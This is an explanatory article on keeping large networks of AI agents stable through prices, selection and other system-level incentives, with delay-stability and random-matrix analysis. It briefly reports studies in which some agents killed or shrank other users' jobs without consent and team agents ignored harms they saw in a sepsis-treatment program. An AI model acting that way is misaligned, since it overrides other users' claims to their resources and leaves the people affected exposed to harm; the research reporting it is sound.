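# Regulating large networks of AI agents through system-level incentives instead of rules for each agent

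## What does it mean to regulate a network by incentives instead of rules?

System-level regulation of AI agents means trying to keep a large network of programs stable and useful by changing the conditions they share, such as the price of a resource or which work is paid, instead of writing instructions for each program. The idea comes from economics and from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. Computer scientists applied it to software in the late 1980s by proposing that programs buy processor time from one another. It has returned with language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses which tools to use, which messages to send and sometimes what to buy. In the broad sense, an agent is any program that chooses its own actions from the information it has, including a script that decides when to submit a job.

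### One server, protected in two ways

Suppose fifty agents with different owners share a server that can finish 1,000 jobs a minute. If together they send more than that, the queue grows and everyone waits. This is called overload, when demand for a shared resource exceeds its capacity.

The operator can rule out overload by limiting every agent to 20 jobs a minute. This quota is a per-agent rule, an instruction or constraint that fixes what one agent may or must do, whatever the state of the network. The drawback is that at night, when forty agents are idle, the other ten must still stop at 20 jobs a minute each, however urgent their work.

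The operator can instead drop the quotas and charge for each job at a rate that rises with load, adding 1 cent for every 200 jobs that arrived in the previous minute. Each agent then sends only the jobs that are worth more to its owner than the charge. The charge is a system-level mechanism, meaning a price, reward, penalty or selection process that responds to the state of the network and leaves each agent to choose its own action. Suppose that at a charge of p cents each agent sends 30 − 2p jobs a minute, so that all fifty send 1,500 − 100p. At 5 cents they send 1,000 jobs a minute, and a load of 1,000 produces a charge of 5 cents. As long as one agent's jobs barely move the charge, no agent can gain by changing its own action alone, which makes this state an equilibrium. At night the charge drops to about 1.4 cents, and the ten working agents run about 273 jobs a minute instead of the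 200 they ran under the quotas.

If the load jumps to 1,200 jobs, the charge rises to 6 cents and the agents cut back. This is negative feedback, a response that pushes a quantity back towards its target, as a thermostat does with temperature. Whether it brings the load back to its target depends on gain and delay. Gain is how strongly agents' choices respond to a change in the signal, here 100 jobs a minute for each cent. Delay is the time between a change in the network and the agents' response to it, here one minute. After the jump of 200 jobs, the charge is 1 cent too high, so the agents send 100 jobs too few. The next charge is half a cent too low, so they send 50 too many, and the swings gradually die out. If the agents were three times as sensitive, with the same equilibrium, the same jump would lead to 300 jobs too few, then 450 too many, and each overload would be larger than the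 last.

The quota rules out overload. The charge makes better use of the server, but it corrects an overload only after it happens, and only if the gain and delay allow.

### A stable state can be a bad one

Stability is the tendency of a system to return to a state after a disturbance. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) tested for it by displacing the system from equilibrium, letting it run by its own laws, and observing whether it returned. The result depends on the disturbance, since a pencil standing on its flat end may return upright after a one-degree tilt but fall after a five-degree tilt. A claim that a network of agents is stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the disturbances.

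A system's return to a state after a disturbance does not make that state desirable. Lit petrol goes back to burning after a disturbance, and Ashby remarked that a fireman would consider this stability highly undesirable. He also described a painful nerve condition with two stable states, one comfortable and one agonising.

The server can have the same problem. If the operator adds a fixed fee of 6 cents to every job, the system settles at 600 jobs a minute and a total charge of 9 cents. It recovers from disturbances exactly as well as before, but 400 places a minute stay empty while owners hold back jobs worth 5 to 9 cents to them that the server could easily run. Even the better equilibrium, at 1,000 jobs, may be poor by other standards, because an agent with a large budget and trivial work can crowd out one with urgent work and no money, and the load figure would still look perfect.

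### Prices, rewards, selection and penalties

System-level mechanisms fall into four families. A price, like the charge on the server, makes an agent pay for what it uses. If the price is right, the agent also pays for the delay its jobs cause others. The right price thus removes an externality, which is a cost or benefit that an agent's action brings to others but that the agent does not bear.

The operator could instead use rewards, paying every agent according to how many jobs finish on time across the whole server. The operator would then have to measure what the network has achieved and decide how to divide the credit among the agents. With penalties, each agent leaves a deposit and loses it if its burst of jobs causes an overload. The operator must trace the overload to its source to apply a penalty, whereas charging a price requires only a count of jobs.

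In selection, successful agents multiply and failing ones disappear. Every week, the operator might copy the agents that produced the most useful results per minute of processor time and delete the worst. This changes the population even if individual agents never notice a signal or change their behavior.

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants, and it can use all four families. The line between incentives and per-agent rules is blurry. A fine for sending more than 20 jobs a minute is effectively the old quota if the rate is the same on a busy afternoon as at three in the morning.

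### Why not simply write the rules?

The oldest argument for incentives is that a central planner can't gather all the knowledge it needs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that this knowledge exists only in scattered pieces, such as which machine stands idle part of the day, which ship has room in its hold, or which surplus stock could meet a shortage. Statistics lose these facts because they lump together items that differ in place and quality. Decisions therefore belong with the person on the spot, who can't see the rest of the economy but can get the necessary information about it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek did not think such adjustments were perfect, but he was impressed that tens of thousands of people move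 in the right direction without an order. Likewise, only the owners know which jobs on the server are urgent, and they would probably say that all of them were if the operator asked.

This argument is weaker when agents buy on people's behalf, because they know their users' preferences imperfectly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that these mistakes distort prices little if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If the agents err in the same direction, as seems likely when they are built on the same few models, prices reflect people's preferences less accurately.

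A more basic objection is that the knowledge may not stay scattered. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the firm does better when they also own the assets that depend on it, which is Hayek's conclusion. But machine learning turns much of this knowledge into data that can be transferred. Walmart, for example, can learn more about customers from sales records than a shopkeeper knows by feel. Once the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the marginal value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could realise without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better when joint direction raises the marginal value by more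 than 60%. The objection is strongest within a single company, because rival owners on a shared server still have reasons to hide their data or to exaggerate, and more processing power does not change those reasons.

The next argument, Ashby's law of requisite variety, comes down to counting. In Ashby's version a disturbance picks a row in a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. No column contains the same outcome twice. To get one outcome every time, the regulator must therefore use a fresh column for each row, and when it runs out of columns a second outcome has to appear. Nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three different outcomes; r disturbances against c responses leave at least r/c. If V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

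V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

A controller with only a few settings cannot keep a network steady if the network can go wrong in thousands of ways that each need a different response. Incentives add the agents' own choices to the available responses. But the law of requisite variety gives only limited support for incentives, because it sets a minimum number of responses and doesn't establish whether they are the right ones. A very capable central controller could also meet that minimum by itself. Slack lowers the minimum. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica reference site, subtracts a term for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances, so a server with plenty of spare capacity needs less regulation of any kind.

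Checking each agent is also difficult in an open network, where anyone can add an agent, owners keep their code private, and new versions arrive all the time. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and an update to one agent makes 999 of the pair tests out of date. An operator who charges for load only has to measure the load each agent adds as it enters the network. But the operator will miss any harm that doesn't show up as load, which may include an agent leaking its user's files.

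### The rules that remain

A charge on jobs works only if the operator knows whom to bill and no agent can forge an account or delete a competitor's work. Every market depends on constraints like these. Even *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), which argues for nearly pure markets inside computers, keeps a minimal "legal" framework with secure ownership and a ban on force.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows what can happen without a ban on taking over other users' resources. Agents working for different users shared a compute budget and had a tool that could stop jobs in progress, including other users' jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher in total value than runs of the same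 scenario without them. A designer who watched only the group's score would have had no reason to forbid takeovers, so a ban needs another justification, such as the users' claim to their own jobs.

Ownership rules matter even when the work is identical. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulated sixteen planning agents and an exact copy of each one's skill, with 64 paid tasks to share, under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier that kept its own earnings. Under the second, it was licensed capacity, so a temporary program without an account did the work and the original's owner collected the payment. Under the third, it was a successor that shared its family's duties. The tasks ran identically each time, down to their completion times, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40 respectively, and ownership of the skill and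 responsibility for the work also changed. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show which rules would cope best with failure. It does show that someone has to decide who counts as a participant before prices can have any effect.

Current proposals keep many rules of this sort. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, combines taxes on externalities and forfeited deposits with verified identities and safety requirements for each agent before entry. It is therefore useful to ask which rules remain in any self-regulating scheme, and whether they are set in the agent's own instructions, the account it pays from, or the platform, where a breach may be technically impossible.

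### Why the question has returned

Developers mostly test their models one at a time, and there is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to groups. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that wouldn't spread misinformation on their own but can together set off an information cascade that amplifies a false belief.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were given two goals that no program could meet together: catch at least 95% of the cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. (On the test patients, the first goal alone costs at least $1,445.) The program was written either by a single agent or by a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos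 Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and no more than about 5 for the two least capable models, though on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all. Diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference between teams and single agents. Agents on a team kept to their own modules and often neither tested the whole program nor acted on the harm they saw.

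Those agents had a common goal, but in Paliskara and colleagues' compute-budget experiment each agent served a different user, and the budget was too small for everyone. Teams whose members could message one another reached 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while a single coordinator acting for all users reached 64% and 32%. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

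In these results, central direction did better than goodwill and a message channel. They don't test incentives, because the agents were not charged for using the budget. The repairs that worked best on these two tasks were per-agent rules that gave one agent a special role. For the sepsis program, that agent was a safety lead with authority over every module, backed by a written safety specification. For the compute budget, it was a team lead told to rank jobs by value, and teams of four and eight with such a lead did better than the coordinator. Neither group of researchers put a price on the budget or tied an agent's pay to the number of patients the program caught, so it remains unknown whether an incentive could have worked as well.

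## When does a network of self-interested parts settle down, and when does it oscillate?

The charge on the fifty-agent server brought the load back to its target when the agents responded mildly, but made the swings grow when they responded three times as strongly. Load can also swing in a network without charges. Agents that look for the least crowded resource are reacting to one another, and if their information is out of date, they all rush to a resource that was empty a while ago.

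*The Ecology of Computation* (Huberman) describes networks in which running programs move between workstations, printers and servers, usually with no central scheduler. *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988) gives an equation for how such a network behaves.

### Two resources and late news

The model has a large number of agents and two resources, say two servers. What an agent gets from a server, its payoff, depends on the fraction of agents using that server, and in the simplest case it falls as the fraction rises. From time to time each agent compares the two servers and takes the one that looks better. Its information has two faults. It is uncertain, so the agent sees each payoff with a random error, and it is late, so the agent sees the network as it was some time ago. The use of resource 1 then changes according to

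df/dt = α[ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

Here f(t) is the fraction of agents using resource 1 at time t; the rest use resource 2. Agents reconsider their choice at rate α, so a fraction αΔt of them reconsider in a short time Δt. Of those, a fraction ρ judge resource 1 to be better, and ρ depends on how crowded resource 1 was after a delay, at time t − τ. Among the agents that reconsider, a fraction f were using resource 1 before and a fraction ρ use it afterwards, so f grows at the rate α(ρ − f).

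To get ρ from the payoffs, Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, assume that agents' errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs of the two resources,

ρ(f) = ½[1 + erf((G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f)) / 2σ)]

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so ρ is one half when the payoffs are equal and close to 1 when resource 1 is clearly better. If σ is small, ρ is almost a step function and nearly all the agents that reconsider choose the same resource, while if σ is large, they choose almost at random. The network is at rest when f = ρ(f), because as many agents then arrive at resource 1 as leave it.

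*Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2008) describes how delayed information disrupts this equilibrium when the two resources are equally good. If resource 1 happens to be slightly emptier, agents move to it, and they keep moving there after it has become the fuller one because their information still shows it as emptier. Once the information catches up, they all switch to resource 2 and overshoot again.

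More current load information would help, but it can only be so current. If every agent checked every resource's load before each request, message traffic would multiply, and the replies would still take time to arrive. Competing providers may also prefer to keep their load figures private. Agents then have to rely on reputation or their own past experience, which are even less current.

### How much delay is too much?

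Suppose something nudges the network away from its resting point by a small amount x. Near that point ρ is almost a straight line, and it slopes downwards because a crowded resource attracts fewer agents. The size of the slope, b, is the gain in this model. The nudge follows the equation

dx/dt = −αx(t) − αb x(t − τ)

The first term takes effect immediately. Agents that reconsider their choices divide in the usual proportions, which gradually removes the disturbance. The second term is the agents' deliberate correction, which takes effect after a delay.

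Now try a solution of the form x = e^(λt). It works if

λ + α + αb e^(−λτ) = 0

and the disturbance dies out if every λ that solves this has a negative real part. With no delay there is only one solution, λ = −α(1 + b), so the network is stable however large the gain. As the delay grows, stability can end only when some λ becomes purely imaginary, λ = iω, which describes a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Putting iω into the equation and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

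cos(ωτ) = −1/b  and  ω = αb sin(ωτ) = α√(b² − 1)

If b is below 1, no angle has a cosine of −1/b, so no delay can destabilise the network. If b is above 1, the network is stable only while

τ < arccos(−1/b) / (α√(b² − 1))

In *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, Bernard and Crauste (2014) credit this exact condition to Hayes. They also prove that, for a given average delay, a single shared delay is the worst case for stability, provided very long delays are exponentially rare. So if the network is stable when every agent's information is exactly one minute old, it is also stable when the age varies between agents but averages one minute.

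With α = 1, the unit of time is the average interval between one agent's decisions. A gain of 2 then allows a delay of up to about 1.21, and a gain of 4 only about 0.47. If agents with a gain of 4 reconsider every ten minutes on average, the network can tolerate information that is 4.7 minutes old. If they reconsider every minute, the limit is 28 seconds. Faster agents need fresher information, so speed alone may not make a network more efficient. An operator could double the tolerable delay by halving α through a limit on how often each agent may switch, but that limit would be a per-agent rule.

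The derivation also shows that, at the border of stability, one full swing lasts between two and four times the delay (exactly three times for a gain of 2). An operator who sees load shift back and forth between two servers every few minutes might therefore look for a load report that is about a minute out of date.

The equation also assumes that agents reconsider at random times, so only a few move at any instant. On the fifty-agent server, all the agents responded to the new charge at the same time, once a minute. With that timing, the swings shrink only if the agents' combined correction is smaller than the disturbance that caused it.

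### Why blurred information steadies the network, and what it costs

Gain depends on how sharply payoffs change with crowding and how clearly the agents see those payoffs. For two identical servers, each with a payoff that falls in a straight line from 1 when empty to 0 when every agent is there, the formula for ρ gives a gain of b = 1/(σ√π), or about 0.56/σ, where σ is the agents' uncertainty. Uncertainty of 0.14 gives a gain of 4, and 0.28 gives a gain of 2. Once σ is above 0.56, the gain is below 1 and the network is stable at any delay. *Beliefs and Cooperation* similarly finds that more uncertainty can stabilise opportunistic agents regardless of the delay, in a model where agents decide whether to cooperate with their group, and reports that computer experiments confirmed this.

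With identical servers the blur appears to do no harm, since an even split is best anyway, but it keeps the agents from adjusting fully when conditions change. Suppose server 1 slows down and its payoff drops by 0.2 at every level of use. Its share of the agents should fall from 50% to 40%. Near the old resting point, the equation predicts that the agents make only a fraction b/(1 + b) of this shift, which is 80% with a gain of 4, two thirds with a gain of 2, and one third with a gain of 0.5. A network with a gain below 1 is stable at any delay, but it makes less than half of the needed adjustment.

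The same loss occurs when the resources differ from the start. Youssefmir and Huberman note that as uncertainty rises, the equilibrium moves away from the best allocation towards an even split. In their main example, G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f). The best allocation puts 75% of the agents on resource 1 and gives every agent 6.25. Solving the equation for three levels of uncertainty gives the following results.

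| Uncertainty σ | Share using resource 1 | Gain b | Longest stable delay (α = 1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 3.4 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.7 | no limit | 6.13 |

The agents give up only about 2% of the best payoff, and in return the network stays stable however long the delays are. The loss would be larger if the two resources differed more.

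But uncertainty flattens ρ only when the agents make different errors, so that some switch early and others late. If they all misjudge the payoffs in the same way, the switching point moves, but they still switch together and the gain stays high. Hadfield and Koh's worry about agents built on the same few models therefore applies to stability as well as to prices.

Steering agents toward a split with a higher total payoff can also make the network less steady. In *Analysis of the Effect of Information Uncertainty on Agents in an Extended Hogg-Huberman Model*, a paper in Japanese, Shibata, Sakawa and colleagues (2005) chose payoffs for which self-interest leads 67% of the agents to resource 1, although the total payoff is highest when 92% use it. They then made some agents considerate by having them also weigh how more use of resource 1 would affect everyone's payoff when comparing the resources.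 In each round, 85% of the agents reconsidered their choice, using fairly accurate information (σ = 0.25) that was one round old.

A population of considerate agents had a better equilibrium than a population of selfish ones but never settled into it. It swung more widely, and its total payoff over 500 rounds was lower. The extra term makes the agents more sensitive to changes in f. For each unit change in f, the difference an agent weighs changes by 2 near the selfish equilibrium and by more than 12 near the considerate one. So a designer who corrects the agents' incentives may also have to shorten the delay or slow the agents down.

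### What happens past the limit

The stability condition applies to small disturbances. In an unstable network the swings grow, but not forever, because f must stay between 0 and 1. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman simulated such networks in 1989 and found persistent oscillations, chaos and long-lived metastable states. The simulations agreed with the equation, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013).

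Chaos here means irregular movement that the equation produces without random input, in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails. Youssefmir and Huberman show a case with the payoffs from the table. Resource 1 becomes more attractive as agents join it, until about two thirds of them use it, and then becomes less attractive. With σ = 0.25 the stability limit is 0.57, but 99% of the agents started with information that was 5 time units old. Use of the resource was chaotic until a procedure that rewards successful strategies stabilized it.

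Klein and colleagues measured how much harm the oscillations do, using 20 agents and two equal resources. In one set-up the resources were like supermarket checkouts, each with a queue and a fixed time of 20 ticks per job. In the other they were like cinemas, each with 15 places worth 15 for the best, 14 for the next and so on, and an agent kept its place for 160 ticks. The results are averages over 100 runs of 4,000 ticks, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

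| Age of the news (ticks) | Checkouts: time to finish a job | Cinemas: value of the place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 ± 4 | 9.6 ± 1.5 |
| 50 | 160 ± 7 | 9.1 ± 1.9 |
| 100 | 167 ± 8 | 7.6 ± 2.1 |

At the checkouts a delay of 50 ticks left the average time unchanged, although the times became less predictable. Swings between two queues don't waste much as long as neither queue runs empty, since both checkouts keep working. In the cinemas the average value fell by 21% at the longest delay. This is easy to see with all twenty agents seated at once: a split of ten and ten gives them places worth 10.5 on average, and a split of fifteen and five only 9.25. Yet the number of completed requests stayed at about 331 throughout, so an operator who counted finished jobs would have noticed nothing. (The same paper damps the swings by having busy resources refuse some requests at random.)

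Chance also affects groups this small. *Beliefs and Cooperation* simulated ten opportunistic agents with a delay of 1 and got swings that were less regular than the equation predicts. A record of load from a small network may therefore not be enough to tell instability from chance. The distinction matters because adding agents would average out random swings but would not fix an unstable feedback loop.

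A network that doesn't oscillate can still be stuck in a poor metastable state. This can happen when a resource improves as more agents use it, such as a store of results that they all add to. If two such stores compete and most agents use the worse one, no agent gains by switching alone. Ceccatto and Huberman (1989), in *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies*, analysed systems of this kind and found that poor states last so long that they are effectively stable, but that the rare move to the best state is extremely fast when it happens. Tests for oscillation would therefore miss the poor state, and a network that has been steady for months may still change suddenly.

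Selfish agents can also settle into a stable state. *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2025) proves that agents who receive proportionally fair payoffs converge to the best set of actions, the one a central coordinator would choose. Roughly, a division is proportionally fair if any change to it would make some agents lose more, in percentage terms, than others gain. The proof uses replicator dynamics, in which an action spreads gradually and in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For this result to hold, the designer therefore has to set proportionally fair payoffs, and the agents have to adjust at a moderate pace.

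### Does size itself make a network unstable?

The number of agents doesn't appear in Huberman and Hogg's equation because payoffs depend on the fraction of agents using each resource. In a network of a million agents, each one therefore has a millionth of the total influence. Assuming that payoffs depend only on fractions fails when more agents join a resource of fixed size. If 150 agents instead of 50 used the server under the same charge, their joint response would be three times as strong, and the swings would grow.

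Ecologists had asked a more general version of the question, about systems whose parts affect one another in many ways. Many believed that complexity made such systems more stable. According to Thorne's *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), MacArthur observed in 1955 that food webs with more alternative pathways for energy are more stable. In 1970 Gardner and Ashby, the latter known for the law of requisite variety, used computer simulations to test how the number of connections affects stability. Robert May argued mathematically in 1972 that large random systems tend to be unstable.

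May's system has S parts. Each part, left alone, returns to equilibrium at a rate d, its self-damping. Any part affects any other with probability C, and the strength of the effect, a_ij, is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ (here a measure of how strong the connections are, not of uncertainty). Small disturbances then follow

dx_i/dt = −d x_i + Σ_j a_ij x_j

The eigenvalues of this system are the growth rates of its different patterns of disturbance. As *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, in a large system they fill a disk in the complex plane with its centre at −d and a radius of σ√(SC). All disturbances die out if the whole disk lies to the left of zero, which means

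σ√(SC) < d

The square root arises because each part receives about SC pushes from others, in random directions. The pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of their number. With d = 1, σ = 0.25 and C = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.79 for a network of 100 agents, which is stable, and 1.58 for a network of 400, which is unstable.

The result assumes that an equilibrium exists, that disturbances are small, that the parts' effects on one another are random and immediate and average zero, and that all the parts have the same self-damping. *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System* adds that May gave no proof, and that Cohen and Newman later pointed out cases in which the criterion can be false. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats May's system as a null model, a baseline for what to expect when nothing is known about the structure. This seems the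 right way to use it, because the criterion refutes the idea that size and complexity are stabilizing in themselves, but it assumes random connections, and engineers don't connect networks at random.

The simplest way to keep a large network stable is to limit the number of partners each agent has. The criterion depends on the product SC, roughly the number of others that affect each part, and not on S alone. If each agent deals with ten others, the left-hand side is 0.79 whether the network has 100 agents, 400 or a million. Weakening each interaction as the network grows has a similar effect.

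A designer can also arrange for influences to oppose each other. Thorne describes a correction by Allesina and Tang for pairs like predator and prey, where growth in the first part helps the second but growth in the second harms the first. The load on the server and the charge for each job are such a pair. If r is the correlation between the two effects in a pair, the stability condition becomes σ√(SC)(1 + r) < d, and r is negative for these pairs. With r = −0.5, the left side falls to 0.79 for the unstable network of 400, which makes it stable.

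Thorne does not use a random matrix. Any set of interactions consists of an exchange component, where the two effects in each pair are equal and opposite, and a remaining imbalance. In Thorne's simplest test, the exchange component cancels out, however strong it is, and the network is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the imbalance is below the lowest self-damping of any part. The test works for a specific network, even if damping varies between parts. A computer can efficiently check more permissive versions of the test and can also calculate how fast disturbances fade. That speed matters because a stable network may still recover too slowly to settle before the next shock.

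*Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) finds that large but finite random systems are more likely to be stable if their parts respond at different rates.

Structure doesn't always make a large network stable. *The Instability of Markets*, by Hogg, Huberman and Youssefmir, applies the random-matrix argument to linked markets and extends its conclusion to distributed computing. Its more realistic cases drop May's assumption that effects cancel on average. If the average effect μ is positive, the largest growth rate for n markets is about μ(n − 1) − D, where D is the average self-damping. The growth rate then rises in proportion to the number of markets instead of the square root of that number.

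They then grouped the markets into a hierarchy, like the branches of a tree, so that effects weaken with each level that separates two markets. In one example, every branch splits in two, D is 3, and the effect is 0.55 between nearest neighbours and shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each further level. Sixteen markets are stable and 32 are not. If all pairs affected each other as strongly as nearest neighbours do, seven markets would be enough to cause instability, so the hierarchy allows a larger stable network but doesn't prevent instability as the network grows. A factor of 0.4 would prevent it, at least on average, because the effects on any one market could never add up to more than 2, however large the network grew. Stability in a large network therefore depends on whether influence weakens faster with distance than the number of partners increases.

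Hogg and colleagues predicted instability, but they speculated that agents would change their connections until the system found a new equilibrium. They also speculated that accepting the instability might be the most reasonable course, since badly informed controls could make matters worse. They offered no evidence that the new equilibrium would be a good one, and the long-lived poor states that Ceccatto and Huberman described are a reason to doubt it.

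Delay also complicates the escapes, because May's criterion and the tests built on it assume that every part responds to current conditions. Take two agents with self-damping 1, where the first pushes the second up with strength 2 and the second pushes the first down with strength 2. This is pure exchange, and without delay it is stable at any strength. If each agent responds to the other's state from τ time units ago, the method used above for the two-resource model gives a limit on τ of about 0.30, beyond which the agents oscillate. An operator therefore needs to know how old the agents' information is as well as who affects whom, and both may be hard to find out in an open network with private code.

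## Does variety among the agents make the network steadier?

Load swings between two servers because agents with the same outdated information make the same choice. If the agents differed more in the age of their information or in their preferences, fewer would move together, and the network might settle without slowing the agents down or making their information less precise. Models from the 1990s support this idea. A 2026 experiment with small language models seems to contradict it, though what the experiment compared makes the contradiction less clear.

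### Letting successful strategies spread

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman describe a procedure that produces variety by selection. Agents that follow effective strategies grow in number at the expense of the others. As a nearly uniform population becomes diverse, the network goes from chaos, through a series of abrupt changes in its behavior, to a fixed point where the use of each resource stays constant.

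Youssefmir and Huberman set out the equations. Suppose the strategies differ only in the age of the information they use. Let f_s be the fraction of agents using strategy s, and η_s the share of the network's total payoff that those agents collect. If agents reconsider their strategy at rate γ, then

df_s/dt = γ(η_s − f_s)

If 1% of the agents use a strategy and collect 1.5% of the payoff, the strategy's share of the population grows towards 1.5%. Agents can produce this growth without knowing which strategy is best or how the network works, for instance if each watches a few others and copies one that does well.

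This procedure stabilized a chaotic two-resource network. Its agents could choose among 100 strategies, with information between 5 and 45 time units old, and nearly all the agents started with the freshest information. Once stable, the network also recovered from shocks.

Every strategy that gained followers used older information than the one nearly all agents started with. Klein and colleagues explain why older information can be an advantage. In a network that swings regularly, information one full swing old is a good guide to the present. Agents that use it pick the emptier resource while the crowd heads for the fuller one, so they earn more, other agents adopt their strategy, and the swings shrink. With a wide range of delays, agents also react to different moments of the swing, so their corrections partly cancel.

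Agents with varied delays can still adjust fully when conditions change, unlike agents with blurred information. Every agent eventually learns of a lasting change, and the network settles at the same allocation as it would with current information. Varied preferences can also steady the network. Youssefmir and Huberman gave all agents information that was 10 time units old and let them choose among 20 strategies, each with a different fixed preference for one of the resources. According to their equations, this network settles where both resources give the same payoff.

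### How much variety is enough, and can the network lose it?

The 1991 paper also establishes the minimum amount of diversity its procedure needs. The delay equation gives that minimum for a simple case. Suppose a fraction u of the agents has current information and the rest has old information. The immediate correction then has a strength of 1 + bu, where b is the gain, and the late correction has a strength of at most b(1 − u). No delay can destabilise the network if the immediate correction is the stronger of the two, which means

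u > (b − 1) / 2b

Youssefmir and Huberman's network, which has a gain of 3.4, stays steady if 35% of its agents have current information, no matter how out of date the other 65% are. If half the agents have current information, the network stays steady at any gain.

If no agent has current information, stability depends on how widely the delays are spread. With equal numbers of agents at each of the 100 delays between 5 and 45, the same equation gives a stable network up to a gain of about 3.8, which would put the paper's example just inside the limit. The agents' information would be 25 time units old on average, whereas a network in which all agents shared a single delay would be stable only up to a delay of 0.57.

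Selection creates this variety but does not preserve it. Once the swings stop, agents earn the same whatever their delay, so the mix drifts at random as they go on switching. Sooner or later it can drift to a mix that is no longer stable. The swings then return, some strategies earn more than others again, and selection pushes the mix back. Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations showed long calm periods with sudden bursts of instability, even with 5,000 agents. They also simulated 2,000 agents with only three delays (0, 3 and 5) at two switching rates. At the faster rate, bursts came more often but ended sooner.

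A strategy that dies out can't return, because a strategy with no users earns no payoff and so gains no new users under the equation. In the simulation with 100 strategies, Youssefmir and Huberman therefore stopped agents from leaving any strategy that had fewer than five users. The reward alone doesn't guarantee variety, so the scheme needed a constraint on individual agents. Having agents sometimes pick a strategy at random would also keep every strategy in use, but it pushes the population towards an equal mix, which makes bursts more likely if that mix is unstable.

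Learning therefore helps stabilize the network here, although too much switching can bring back the instability. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies learning agents that face delayed feedback from an institution, similarly attributes instability to the agents' reactivity to delayed signals, not to learning itself. It also cites Iijima's result that delay has no effect on stability in a class of models, so conclusions from one delay equation may not hold for every network.

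### Refusing requests at random

Klein and colleagues object that in an open network nobody controls how the agents choose, so an operator can't rely on them to adopt a helpful mix of strategies. They put the variety into the resources instead, by having each resource refuse new requests at random with a probability proportional to its current load. Two agents with the same information and reasoning may then get different results, one accepted and the other refused, and busier resources turn away a larger share of requests.

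In the simulated checkouts, with information 100 ticks old, random refusal cut the average time for a job from 167 ticks to 161. But the checkouts refused about a third of all requests, which agents then had to resend. In the simulated cinemas, where agents compete for good seats, both the benefit and the drawback were larger.

| Cinemas | No refusals | Always refusing at random | Refusing only during swings |
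|---|---|---|---|
| Current information: value of the place | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Requests refused | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Requests completed | 331 | 303 | 327 |
| 100 ticks old: value of the place | 7.6 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Requests refused | 3% | 66% | 54% |
| Requests completed | 331 | 300 | 305 |

The last column shows a version that switches on automatically. Every 20 ticks, a resource records its load and searches its last 30 records for a regular wave. It starts refusing requests only if the wave is strong enough. Total demand can also rise and fall in waves, but comparing the two resources' load records is enough to tell the cases apart, because waves in demand fill both resources together, while late information makes one fill as the other empties.

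Random refusal is a system-level mechanism, but its effect still depends on how agents respond to being refused. In the simulation, a refused agent went to the other resource. Agents could instead repeat their requests at the same resource until they got through, and if many did, refusals would add traffic without moving much load. Klein and colleagues tested only two resources and only agents that switched when refused.

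### The El Farol problem

In the models so far, every agent uses one resource or the other, so total demand is fixed and only the split between the two can go wrong. In many real networks, an agent can also decide not to ask for either. The standard model for this is the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each of N people decides independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if no more than C of them turn up. Any prediction that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded, and if they all expect a crowd, they stay at home and it is empty.

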